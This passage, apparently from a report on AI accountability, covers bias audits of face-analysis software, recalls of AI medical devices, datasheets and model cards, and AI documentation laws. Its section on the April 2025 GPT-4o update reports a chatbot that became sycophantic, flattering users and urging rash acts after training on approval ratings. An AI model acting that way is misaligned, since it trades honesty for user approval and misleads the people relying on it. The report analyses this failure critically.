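Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each program's errors. Poor photographs do not fully explain this. The South African portraits were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin tones, yet every error Microsoft's program made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

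The companies could have foreseen the problem. A 2012 study found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women and for Black people, and in 2015 NIST reported that gender classification programs did worse on women's faces. A test would also have been cheap for companies of this size, since Buolamwini and Gebru ran theirs with public photographs, three people to label them and a dermatologist to decide the final skin-type labels.

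Fixing the programs was evidently feasible too. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* points out that this shows the improvements were possible but doesn't prove that the audit caused them. The gain might be smaller on other photographs, because the companies knew what kind of test to prepare for.

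In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering its gender-prediction feature to new customers, partly because people could use the predictions to discriminate. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) still found disparities in commercial gender prediction on one set of cricketers' photographs, ranging from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++.

Police and border agencies mostly use a different technology, face recognition, which estimates whether two photographs show the same person. It has become much more accurate, but large relative differences in error rates between groups remain. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported that ten leading systems wrongly matched West Africans about 23 times as often, on average, as Eastern Europeans. The ratios are less reliable for narrower groups, such as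 West African women over 65, because there are fewer photographs. By March 2026 there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors.

A developer can no longer plausibly claim not to have thought of testing by group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists error rates by age, sex and region of birth for the algorithms that companies submit. Deployers also have less excuse. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published worrying results for the face-matching software in the national police database, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The software dated from 2020, and its maker had since updated it several times. If a newer version was less biased, the police may be more to blame for keeping the old one than the maker is for its original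 testing.

### Recalls of medical devices

The company in the invented case would probably need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its classifier in the United States. The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not require a prospective test, in which researchers follow new patients. Many devices therefore reach hospitals with little or no clinical evaluation.

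In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled medical devices (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

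This is suggestive but does not prove that missing tests caused the recalls. Companies that skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways. Some makers may have done tests they did not report publicly, and Lee and colleagues could not follow the newest devices for long. A recall can also concern hardware rather than the trained model. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The true association could well be weaker than 2.8.

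Still, the maker of a device knows whether it has tested the device on patients and can foresee that laboratory results may not hold up in a clinic. Healthcare Brew cites a medical review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before release often do worse in varied real-world settings.

The burden of closing the gap depends on the kind of test. A prospective trial can delay a product for a long time, which hurts patients if the product is good. Retrospective tests, on stored records or images, are usually much cheaper. Among the recalled devices, those with retrospective tests averaged 1.9 recalls each, those with prospective trials 2.0, and those with no reported validation 3.4. This is weak evidence that retrospective tests are nearly as good as prospective trials, because there were only 60 devices and a few were recalled many times, but it makes it harder to defend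 doing no clinical test at all. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, so a useful device would not have to wait for the full trial.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to please users rather than give them honest or sensible answers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

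OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the decision. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

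Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model on the strength of the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

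The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to score well in both training and the test. Test data that are too close to the training data cause a similar problem, but here the overlap was in how OpenAI scored the answers.

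OpenAI could have foreseen sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A basic test would probably have taken little work. The company could have written a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong or about to do something rash, and compared the old and new versions' answers. In this case, leaving out a test for a known risk was a more obvious failure than rushing safety tests, which some lawsuits accuse OpenAI of doing.

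OpenAI was less clearly at fault for overruling its testers. Their concern was vague, and some worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they did so before most releases, the company could not have stopped for every one. But it could have spent a few days finding out what felt off, since an update to a chatbot's personality was hardly urgent. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good, which would make a second such failure harder to excuse.

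### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Developers of general-purpose models can argue that no set of tests covers everything people will do with their models. People ask ChatGPT for help with homework, contracts and suicidal thoughts, and they keep finding new uses. OpenAI concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

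This is a good reason not to blame a developer for every failure it did not predict. But a developer that knows its tests are incomplete can release the model to a few people first, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A developer that ran 3,000 tests would probably miss it, while a trial with 500,000 conversations would produce about five examples, which the developer would still have to notice. OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, but it failed to catch the problem because the company did not measure sycophancy. Monitoring after the full release worked better, since the company recognised the problem within two days and could return to the previous model.

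A staged release also exposes the first users to risks that the developer does not yet understand. OpenAI's plan for an optional "alpha" phase partly addresses this problem, because people would choose to take part. But volunteers may be more experienced or less vulnerable than other users, so the company would still need to monitor the wider release.

The invented company could run a safer trial, in which dermatologists examined every patient as usual without seeing the classifier's answers. The company might decide in advance to pause if the classifier missed four or more of the first 20 melanomas on dark skin. If the classifier's true detection rate were 94.7%, the company would have only about a 2% chance of pausing unnecessarily. If the rate were 70%, it would have an 89% chance of discovering the problem before any patient relied on the classifier. Melanoma is rare in dark-skinned patients,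 so the trial would need hospitals that treat many of them, and it might take months.

After the classifier's release, a hospital may not discover a missed melanoma until the patient returns much later with a more advanced cancer. The company would have to arrange for hospitals to report these cases along with the patients' skin tone. If it never asked for the reports, it could not fairly use their absence as evidence that the classifier worked.

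## What do datasheets and model cards record?

An investigator judging whether a developer was careless needs to know what the developer tested, what it knew and when. By the time a missed melanoma comes to light, the engineers may have left, and nobody may remember why the training set had 300 images of dark skin instead of 3,000. In 2018, two overlapping groups of researchers proposed standard documents that developers would write while they still remembered these details. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a trained model.

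### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers publish one for every component, however simple, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They do this because a seemingly trivial variation in one capacitor can seriously affect a finished circuit. Datasets had no such standard, although their faults can spread through a system in a similar way.

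Gebru and colleagues wrote more than 50 questions, in seven groups:

- **Motivation:** who created the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money.
- **Composition:** what the dataset contains and lacks, whether it represents the population it came from, and which groups of people appear in it and in what proportions.
- **Collection:** how and when people gathered the data, how they chose the sample, and whether the people in it consented.
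- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** which tasks the dataset suits and which it does not.
- **Distribution:** who may have the data, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

A dataset's creators are supposed to read all the datasheet's questions before they collect any data, so that they can still change their plans. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers. A data engineer who has to write down the proportion of dark-skinned patients may realise that it is too small.

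The researchers who proposed datasheets tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they had their own section, so the researchers spread those questions through the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. They warn that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

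### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It starts with basic details, such as the model's developer and version, followed by its intended uses and the uses that the developer considers out of scope. The developer then lists factors that might affect performance, which can be groups of people, equipment such as cameras, or conditions such as lighting. Further sections cover the performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

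Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down the results by each factor and by combinations of factors, such as age and sex together, with confidence intervals where possible. They were less strict about training data, because it may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement. In that case, they asked for at least basic details of how the groups were distributed in the data.

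The most useful prompt for finding evaluation gaps, though easy to overlook, requires developers to list the factors that could foreseeably matter and the factors they actually tested, and to explain any difference. In their sample card for a smile detector tested on photographs of celebrities, Mitchell and colleagues listed skin type as relevant but had no labels for it. They reported results only by age and gender and recorded the omission under caveats, where readers could see it.

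The other sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" compares two versions of a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. The early version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. The paper suggests that teams might find such biases earlier if model cards were routine.

### The invented classifier's documents

The invented company might have filled in some entries like this, if it had recorded its patients' skin tones.

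| Document | Prompt | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How many items? | 10,000 images, labelled as cancer or harmless |
| Datasheet | Which groups, in what proportions? | Dark skin 300 (3%), lighter skin 9,700 (97%) |
| Datasheet | How was the sample chosen? | All suitable images from the clinics that agreed to take part |
| Model card | Intended use | To help doctors decide which moles to examine further |
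| Model card | Relevant factors | Skin tone, age, type of camera |
| Model card | Results by group | Lighter skin: 919 of 970 melanomas caught (95% interval 93–96%). Dark skin: 21 of 30 (52–83%) |
| Model card | Caveats | Too few melanomas on dark skin for a precise estimate |

The results by group show the failure directly. The datasheet's figure of 3% gives an earlier but weaker warning, since a small group does not always get bad results. The figure could also be misleading, because it does not show how many of the 300 images contained cancer. If only 12 did, the classifier would have had very few examples of melanoma on dark skin to learn from. To discover this, the company would have had to count the cancers within each group, which is more than the question about proportions requires.

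If the company had no skin-tone labels, an honest engineer would have had to write "not recorded" in the datasheet and leave skin tone out of the model card's tested factors. A hospital that read this would still have known to ask for a test. But neither format forces the company to be honest, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

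### Half-empty cards

Many developers publish their models and datasets on Hugging Face, a website that offers templates for both kinds of document. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which sections the developers had filled in.

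| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they made the model and much less often how well it worked. When they reported test results, they tended to give a single average for the whole test set, which would have hidden the invented classifier's failure.

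The pattern was similar for data. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 had a card with any text in it. Among the 100 most downloaded of these, 86% had all five recommended sections, but the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

These figures are several years old, and more recent samples look better. *AI Transparency Atlas* checked 100 model cards in 2025 and found that over 90% included test measures and roughly 60% included out-of-scope uses.

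In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 cards for popular models had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. The 18 cards were about twice as long as the typical card for a popular model. The studies' samples are small and their methods differ, so comparing the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) figures with the older ones does not establish a trend.

A completed section can still be wrong or useless. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a study of machine-readable inventories of model components, warns that counting filled fields can overestimate the quality of documentation. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the sources of datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They reported that licence information on popular hosting sites had an omission rate of over 70% and, as a separate measure,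 an error rate of over 50%. A licence is one of the easier things to check, so there is little reason to expect entries about bias to be more accurate. In an interview study described in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers were also selective about which ethical issues they documented.

### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

The best evidence that documentation changes behaviour comes from an experiment in Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave machine-learning engineers an unfamiliar face-recognition training set and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. These engineers noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied heavily on the datasheet to work out what a problem involved. According to a student presentation by Mishra (2021), there were 23 engineers,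 and all but one of those who had a datasheet opened it.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and people thinking aloud for a researcher may read more carefully than people with a deadline. Because Boyd tested engineers who received a datasheet, her results support the claim that datasheets help the users of a dataset. They provide little evidence about whether writing one would have made the invented company's data engineer look for more clinics.

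*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who were asked to answer questions from the datasheet. Their existing documentation was largely ad hoc, and they did not connect it with responsible AI. They wanted to automate as much of it as possible, which Gebru and colleagues had opposed. Software can count images by skin tone more reliably than a tired engineer can, but it cannot make anyone think about the result. A company could automate the counts and still require a person to explain them.

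Liang and colleagues tested whether cards affect how many people use a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while those of comparable models did not change significantly. The cards made no clear difference in the other batch of 26, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Even if the increase is real, it gives developers a commercial reason to write cards but does not show that users chose safer models. Writing a card does take little time, at least for someone who does not have to run new tests.

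### System cards and the Transparency Index

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, often publish longer documents called system cards. These typically describe tests for dangerous abilities, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, and the safeguards the company added. They can contain far more about testing than a two-page model card, but often little about data. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, but its technical report gave no details of how the company had built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety.

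Some cards come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. When a card is late, people who have already started relying on the model had to make that decision without it. A late card is also weaker evidence of what the company knew at release, because its staff can write it with hindsight.

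The broadest measure of what such companies disclose is an annual index that awards up to 100 points, one for each item of information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing resources, and how people used their models and with what effects. Most published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects a model's ability or its memorization of the test data.

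Companies changed less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time, with an average of only 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

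Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Published weights let an investigator test such a model as much as she likes, but without that information she cannot use data attribution to trace a failure to its source.

### Who decided, and what did they reject?

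Even a complete set of these documents would omit much of what an investigator needs. Suppose the invented company's model card states that training lasted 60 epochs. Developers often publish such settings, which appeared in 39.5% of the completed training sections that Liang and colleagues studied. But an investigator could not tell from the number whether training ended because the validation loss had stopped improving, the budget had run out, or an engineer had gone on leave. The card also would not mention the checkpoint that caught 28 of the 30 melanomas on dark skin, because the company never released it.

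For datasheets, Gebru and colleagues ask why a sample is unrepresentative, and for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues ask why the developer chose a particular threshold or measure. Both formats record which organisation or team made the dataset or model, but not who approved a disputed choice. Neither has a standard entry for rejected alternatives or for why the team stopped collecting data, training or testing. The Transparency Index's 100 items also omit the reason for ending the final training run and the name of the person who decided, though they include the run's length and a chart of how the company is organised.

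Other formats come closer. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Ben Hutchinson and other researchers proposed treating a dataset like engineered infrastructure, with a document for each stage of its life. The team would write requirements before collecting data, followed by a design, a diary of the work, a testing report and a maintenance plan. An investigator could compare the requirements with the finished dataset. If the requirements called for 2,000 images of dark skin and the dataset had 300, somebody must have accepted the shortfall, and the diary should help identify them.

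*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) describes an internal audit that a company carries out before releasing a system. The auditors define the system's purpose, find out who is building it and whom it affects, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, run tests, and weigh the risks before the company decides whether to go ahead. Using a method from safety engineering, they list the ways the system might fail and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. They keep everything in a design history file, as makers of medical devices already do.

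An internal audit creates records that outsiders could later examine, but the auditors work for the company, which can overrule them and keep the records secret. Still, if the audit listed "misses melanomas on dark skin" as a possible failure, the company could no longer claim that nobody had thought of it.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting test results that links scores to the benchmark's description and to a log of each run, including the prompts, answers and settings. This would help an investigator check what a developer tested, but not why the developer stopped testing at that point.

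A much simpler record might be enough for many decisions. Software engineers have long kept short notes on important design choices, and the invented company could have kept one like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stop collecting images at 10,000 |
| Date and person | March 3, product manager |
| What the team knew | 300 images show dark skin; nobody has tested performance on them |
| Alternative | Add two clinics with many dark-skinned patients, at a cost of $40,000 and eight weeks |
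| Reason for rejecting it | It would delay the launch |
| When to reconsider | If results on dark skin are worse than on lighter skin |

An investigator would learn more about fault from these few lines than from all the company's other documents. They would take perhaps ten minutes to write. They would also protect the data engineer, who suggested the two clinics and might otherwise share the blame for the shortage.

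A company has good reason not to keep frank records of its decisions. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that even a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk. A note recording a decision to put a launch date ahead of a safety improvement is much riskier, because a patient's lawyer could use it as evidence of fault. Managers who expect this may make such decisions by telephone, or record only reasons that would look acceptable in court. Companies sometimes publish frank accounts after a failure. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update described the testers' doubts and the company's reasons for overriding them, which is more than a model card would normally contain. But OpenAI wrote it after the public had noticed the problem, and chose what to include.

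### Description and accountability

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. But a company can describe a bad model accurately in a card and go on selling it. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish accountability as a virtue, the quality of being open and responsive, from accountability as a mechanism, as in Bovens's definition. They note that proposals for documents such as datasheets and model cards are often concerned with the virtue. A company that publishes a thorough card has shown some openness, but that alone does not meet Bovens's definition.

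Documents can make it much easier for others to create accountability, though they do not create it on their own. A hospital could refuse to buy any classifier whose documents lack results by skin tone, and a regulator could require those results before approving one. Some laws already require certain documents. Outsiders can also check published figures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found providers claimed significantly better performance than independent users got.

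Accountability depends partly on who receives the documents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews 13 organisations and finds uneven progress, while voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator that can ask questions and impose fines may produce more accountability than a public card that no one has to defend. But a hospital choosing between two classifiers can't see that report, and neither can a patient who wants to know why a classifier failed in her case.

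Documents can also help a developer avoid responsibility. Among the 100 most downloaded models in the study by Liang and colleagues, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not a clinical diagnostic tool. Many of these are sensible, since a researcher who gives away an experimental model cannot supervise everyone who downloads it. The invented company would not have this excuse if it wrote "not tested on dark skin" and then sold the classifier to hospitals it knew had many dark-skinned patients. A hospital that ignored the warning would bear some of the blame, but the company could easily have had its existing test images labelled by skin tone.

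## Which records does the law require?

Datasheets and model cards began as voluntary documents, but some laws now require developers to record much of the same information. The European Union has the most detailed rules, though most of them do not apply yet. California and New York require less, and only from companies that build generative or very large models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices.

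Article 10 requires developers to keep track of where their training, validation and test data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure and which biases they may contain. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to fill them. The maker of the invented classifier would therefore have had to ask whether 300 images of dark skin were enough. It might have objected that skin-tone labels can reveal ethnic origin, which European privacy law treats as sensitive. That objection has been weaker since July 2026, when an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

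Article 11 requires a technical file before the system goes on sale. Annex IV lists its contents, which include:

- the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise;
- datasheets (the Annex uses the word) on the origin, selection and labelling of the training data;
- accuracy for particular groups of people as well as overall;
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

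The signatures matter because they connect a named person to a result.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it is in use. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if a missed melanoma is discovered two years later. The logs cover use, not development, so they might show which version of the classifier processed a patient's photograph but not why the company chose that version.

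The developer must keep the technical file for ten years and show it to regulators on request. Regulators can also demand the training and test data. The file is not public. A hospital gets only the instructions for use, which must describe the system's accuracy and known limits, and a patient has no right to the file. A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

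None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For AI in regulated products, such as the invented classifier, it postponed them to August 2, 2028. If the company sold the classifier before that date and never significantly changed its design, the duties would not apply to it. EU medical-device law already requires a technical file, but does not require this much detail about training data.

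Article 53, on general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027. Developers must document the model's data, training and test results, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request this documentation, and companies that build on the model get a shorter version. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of most free, open-source models need only the public summary and a copyright policy. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, again up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

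### California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, even free of charge, to publish a summary of the system's training data. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the summary's twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, the types of labels, any cleaning, and the period in which the developer collected the data. The topics do not include the groups of people the data cover or the accuracy of the labels. The law covers a medical chatbot but not the invented classifier, because the classifier generates no content.

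The published summaries can be very general. OpenAI's covers its systems together and names broad sources such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* An investigator could not use it to find the 50 web pages that taught a chatbot a false claim about moles. AB 2013 sets no penalty. The state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition, and its justice department has requested money to enforce AB 2013.

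Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that California was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. It also argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California replied that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, so the duty remains in force.

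Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that the ruling could undo other disclosure laws. The effect would depend largely on the court's reasons. If the court found only that AB 2013 is too vague, legislators could write a clearer law. If it held that the Constitution strongly protects developers from having to publish facts about their products, the ruling would threaten most of the American laws described here.

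### Frontier models in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may black out trade secrets, but must keep the full version for five years.

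A risk is "catastrophic" here only if it is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or acts without human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A classifier that missed thousands of melanomas would therefore not qualify.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

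The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles California's law. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a second violation can cost $3 million. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office and name three contacts who can answer its questions. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

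The final version is weaker than the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The earlier bill would also have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Losing that requirement may matter more to an investigator, who cannot check a test from a summary of its results.

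Congress could still override the state laws, though an executive order cannot. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A draft bill in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined such a block with a federal duty of care and a power to stop the release of unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had enacted neither by early December. If it replaced the state laws with a duty of care but no duty to keep records, courts would have to judge developers' decisions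 from whatever documents survived.

### Decisions that the AI laws leave out

The table compares what each law requires developers to record or publish about their decisions.

| Decision | EU: high-risk systems (from 2027–28) | EU: general-purpose models | AB 2013 | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | Yes, with gaps and possible biases | Yes, plus public summary | Public summary | No |
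| How to train | Yes, with reasons for main choices | Yes, with reasons for main choices | No | No |
| When to stop collecting data | Not expressly | Not expressly | Collection dates only | No |
| When to stop training | Not expressly | Training time only | No | No |
| Which checkpoints or models to reject | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | No |
| What to test | Yes, with results by group | Yes, with results | No | Summaries, for catastrophic risks only |
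| Whether to release | Signed declaration that the system complies | Not expressly | No | General procedure, not who decided |

None of these laws expressly requires anyone to record why training ended or which alternatives the team rejected. A European regulator could argue that such a decision is a "key design choice", which Annex IV covers, but a company could disagree in good faith. The hypothetical company could produce a complete file without mentioning the checkpoint it rejected or the two clinics it turned down.

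Older rules for medical devices require better records of who made decisions. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality regulations have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires makers to record each design review, including who took part and when. FDA inspectors can read these records. A company that discussed the image shortage at a design review would have to keep a record of it, although the standard was not written with checkpoints in mind. Makers of general-purpose chatbots have no equivalent duty in the United States.

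### What a lawsuit can uncover

American courts can order companies to hand over many documents that no regulator sees. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence, a patient's lawyer could demand the invented company's emails, test results and meeting notes. She could also question the product manager under oath about why image collection stopped at 10,000. Och points out in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs need not know at the start who was responsible. They can sue several companies and use discovery to find out which one made the decision.

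Discovery could let outsiders use some of the technical methods for tracing failures. Federal rules let a party ask to test or sample electronic material, which could include the model's weights and training data. But the lawsuit must usually survive an early motion to dismiss, the request must be proportionate to what is at stake, and somebody has to pay the experts. Most European courts allow only narrower discovery, although the EU's new Product Liability Directive will let them order defendants to disclose evidence.

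A company can withhold some documents under legal privilege. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects most material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an engineer emailed the company's lawyer that the classifier caught 21 of 30 melanomas, the company could withhold the email, but the engineer would still have to give the number if asked. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering discussion does not make it privileged. Companies sometimes try this anyway, and arguments about it can delay a case for months.

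A judge can order the company to hand over its training data even if the data is a trade secret, and can forbid the patient's lawyers and experts from showing it to anyone else. The patient may then win her case, or more likely settle it, but the next patient's lawyer has to start again without the data.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Fear of lawsuits can discourage frank records. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it also discourages developers from investigating risks at all. Evidence of a danger can help an injured person prove what caused the harm. It can also show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages on top of compensation.

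Suppose managers at the invented company suspect, before release, that the classifier does badly on dark skin. They expect ten patients to sue for $500,000 each. Without test results, each patient has a 20% chance of winning. If the company tests for the problem, finds it and sells the classifier anyway, the chance rises to 60% and punitive damages double the award. For simplicity, assume fixing the problem would prevent all ten lawsuits.

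| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do not test | 10 × 20% × $500,000 = $1 million |
| Test and sell anyway | 10 × 60% × $1 million = $6 million |
| Test and fix | $40,000 for more images, plus the cost of the delay |

If the delay would cost more than $960,000, not testing is the cheapest choice. The company avoids the test because it would have to act on the result, and patients bear the consequences.

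Ramakrishnan gives a similar example about releasing a model's weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log who uses it, so victims of a cyberattack may be able to prove that the attacker used that model. Victims often cannot prove this if the developer has published the weights, so the requirement to prove causation rewards the riskier kind of release. He thinks making developers pay regardless of fault would not solve the problem, because evidence that a product causes harm would then cost them even more.

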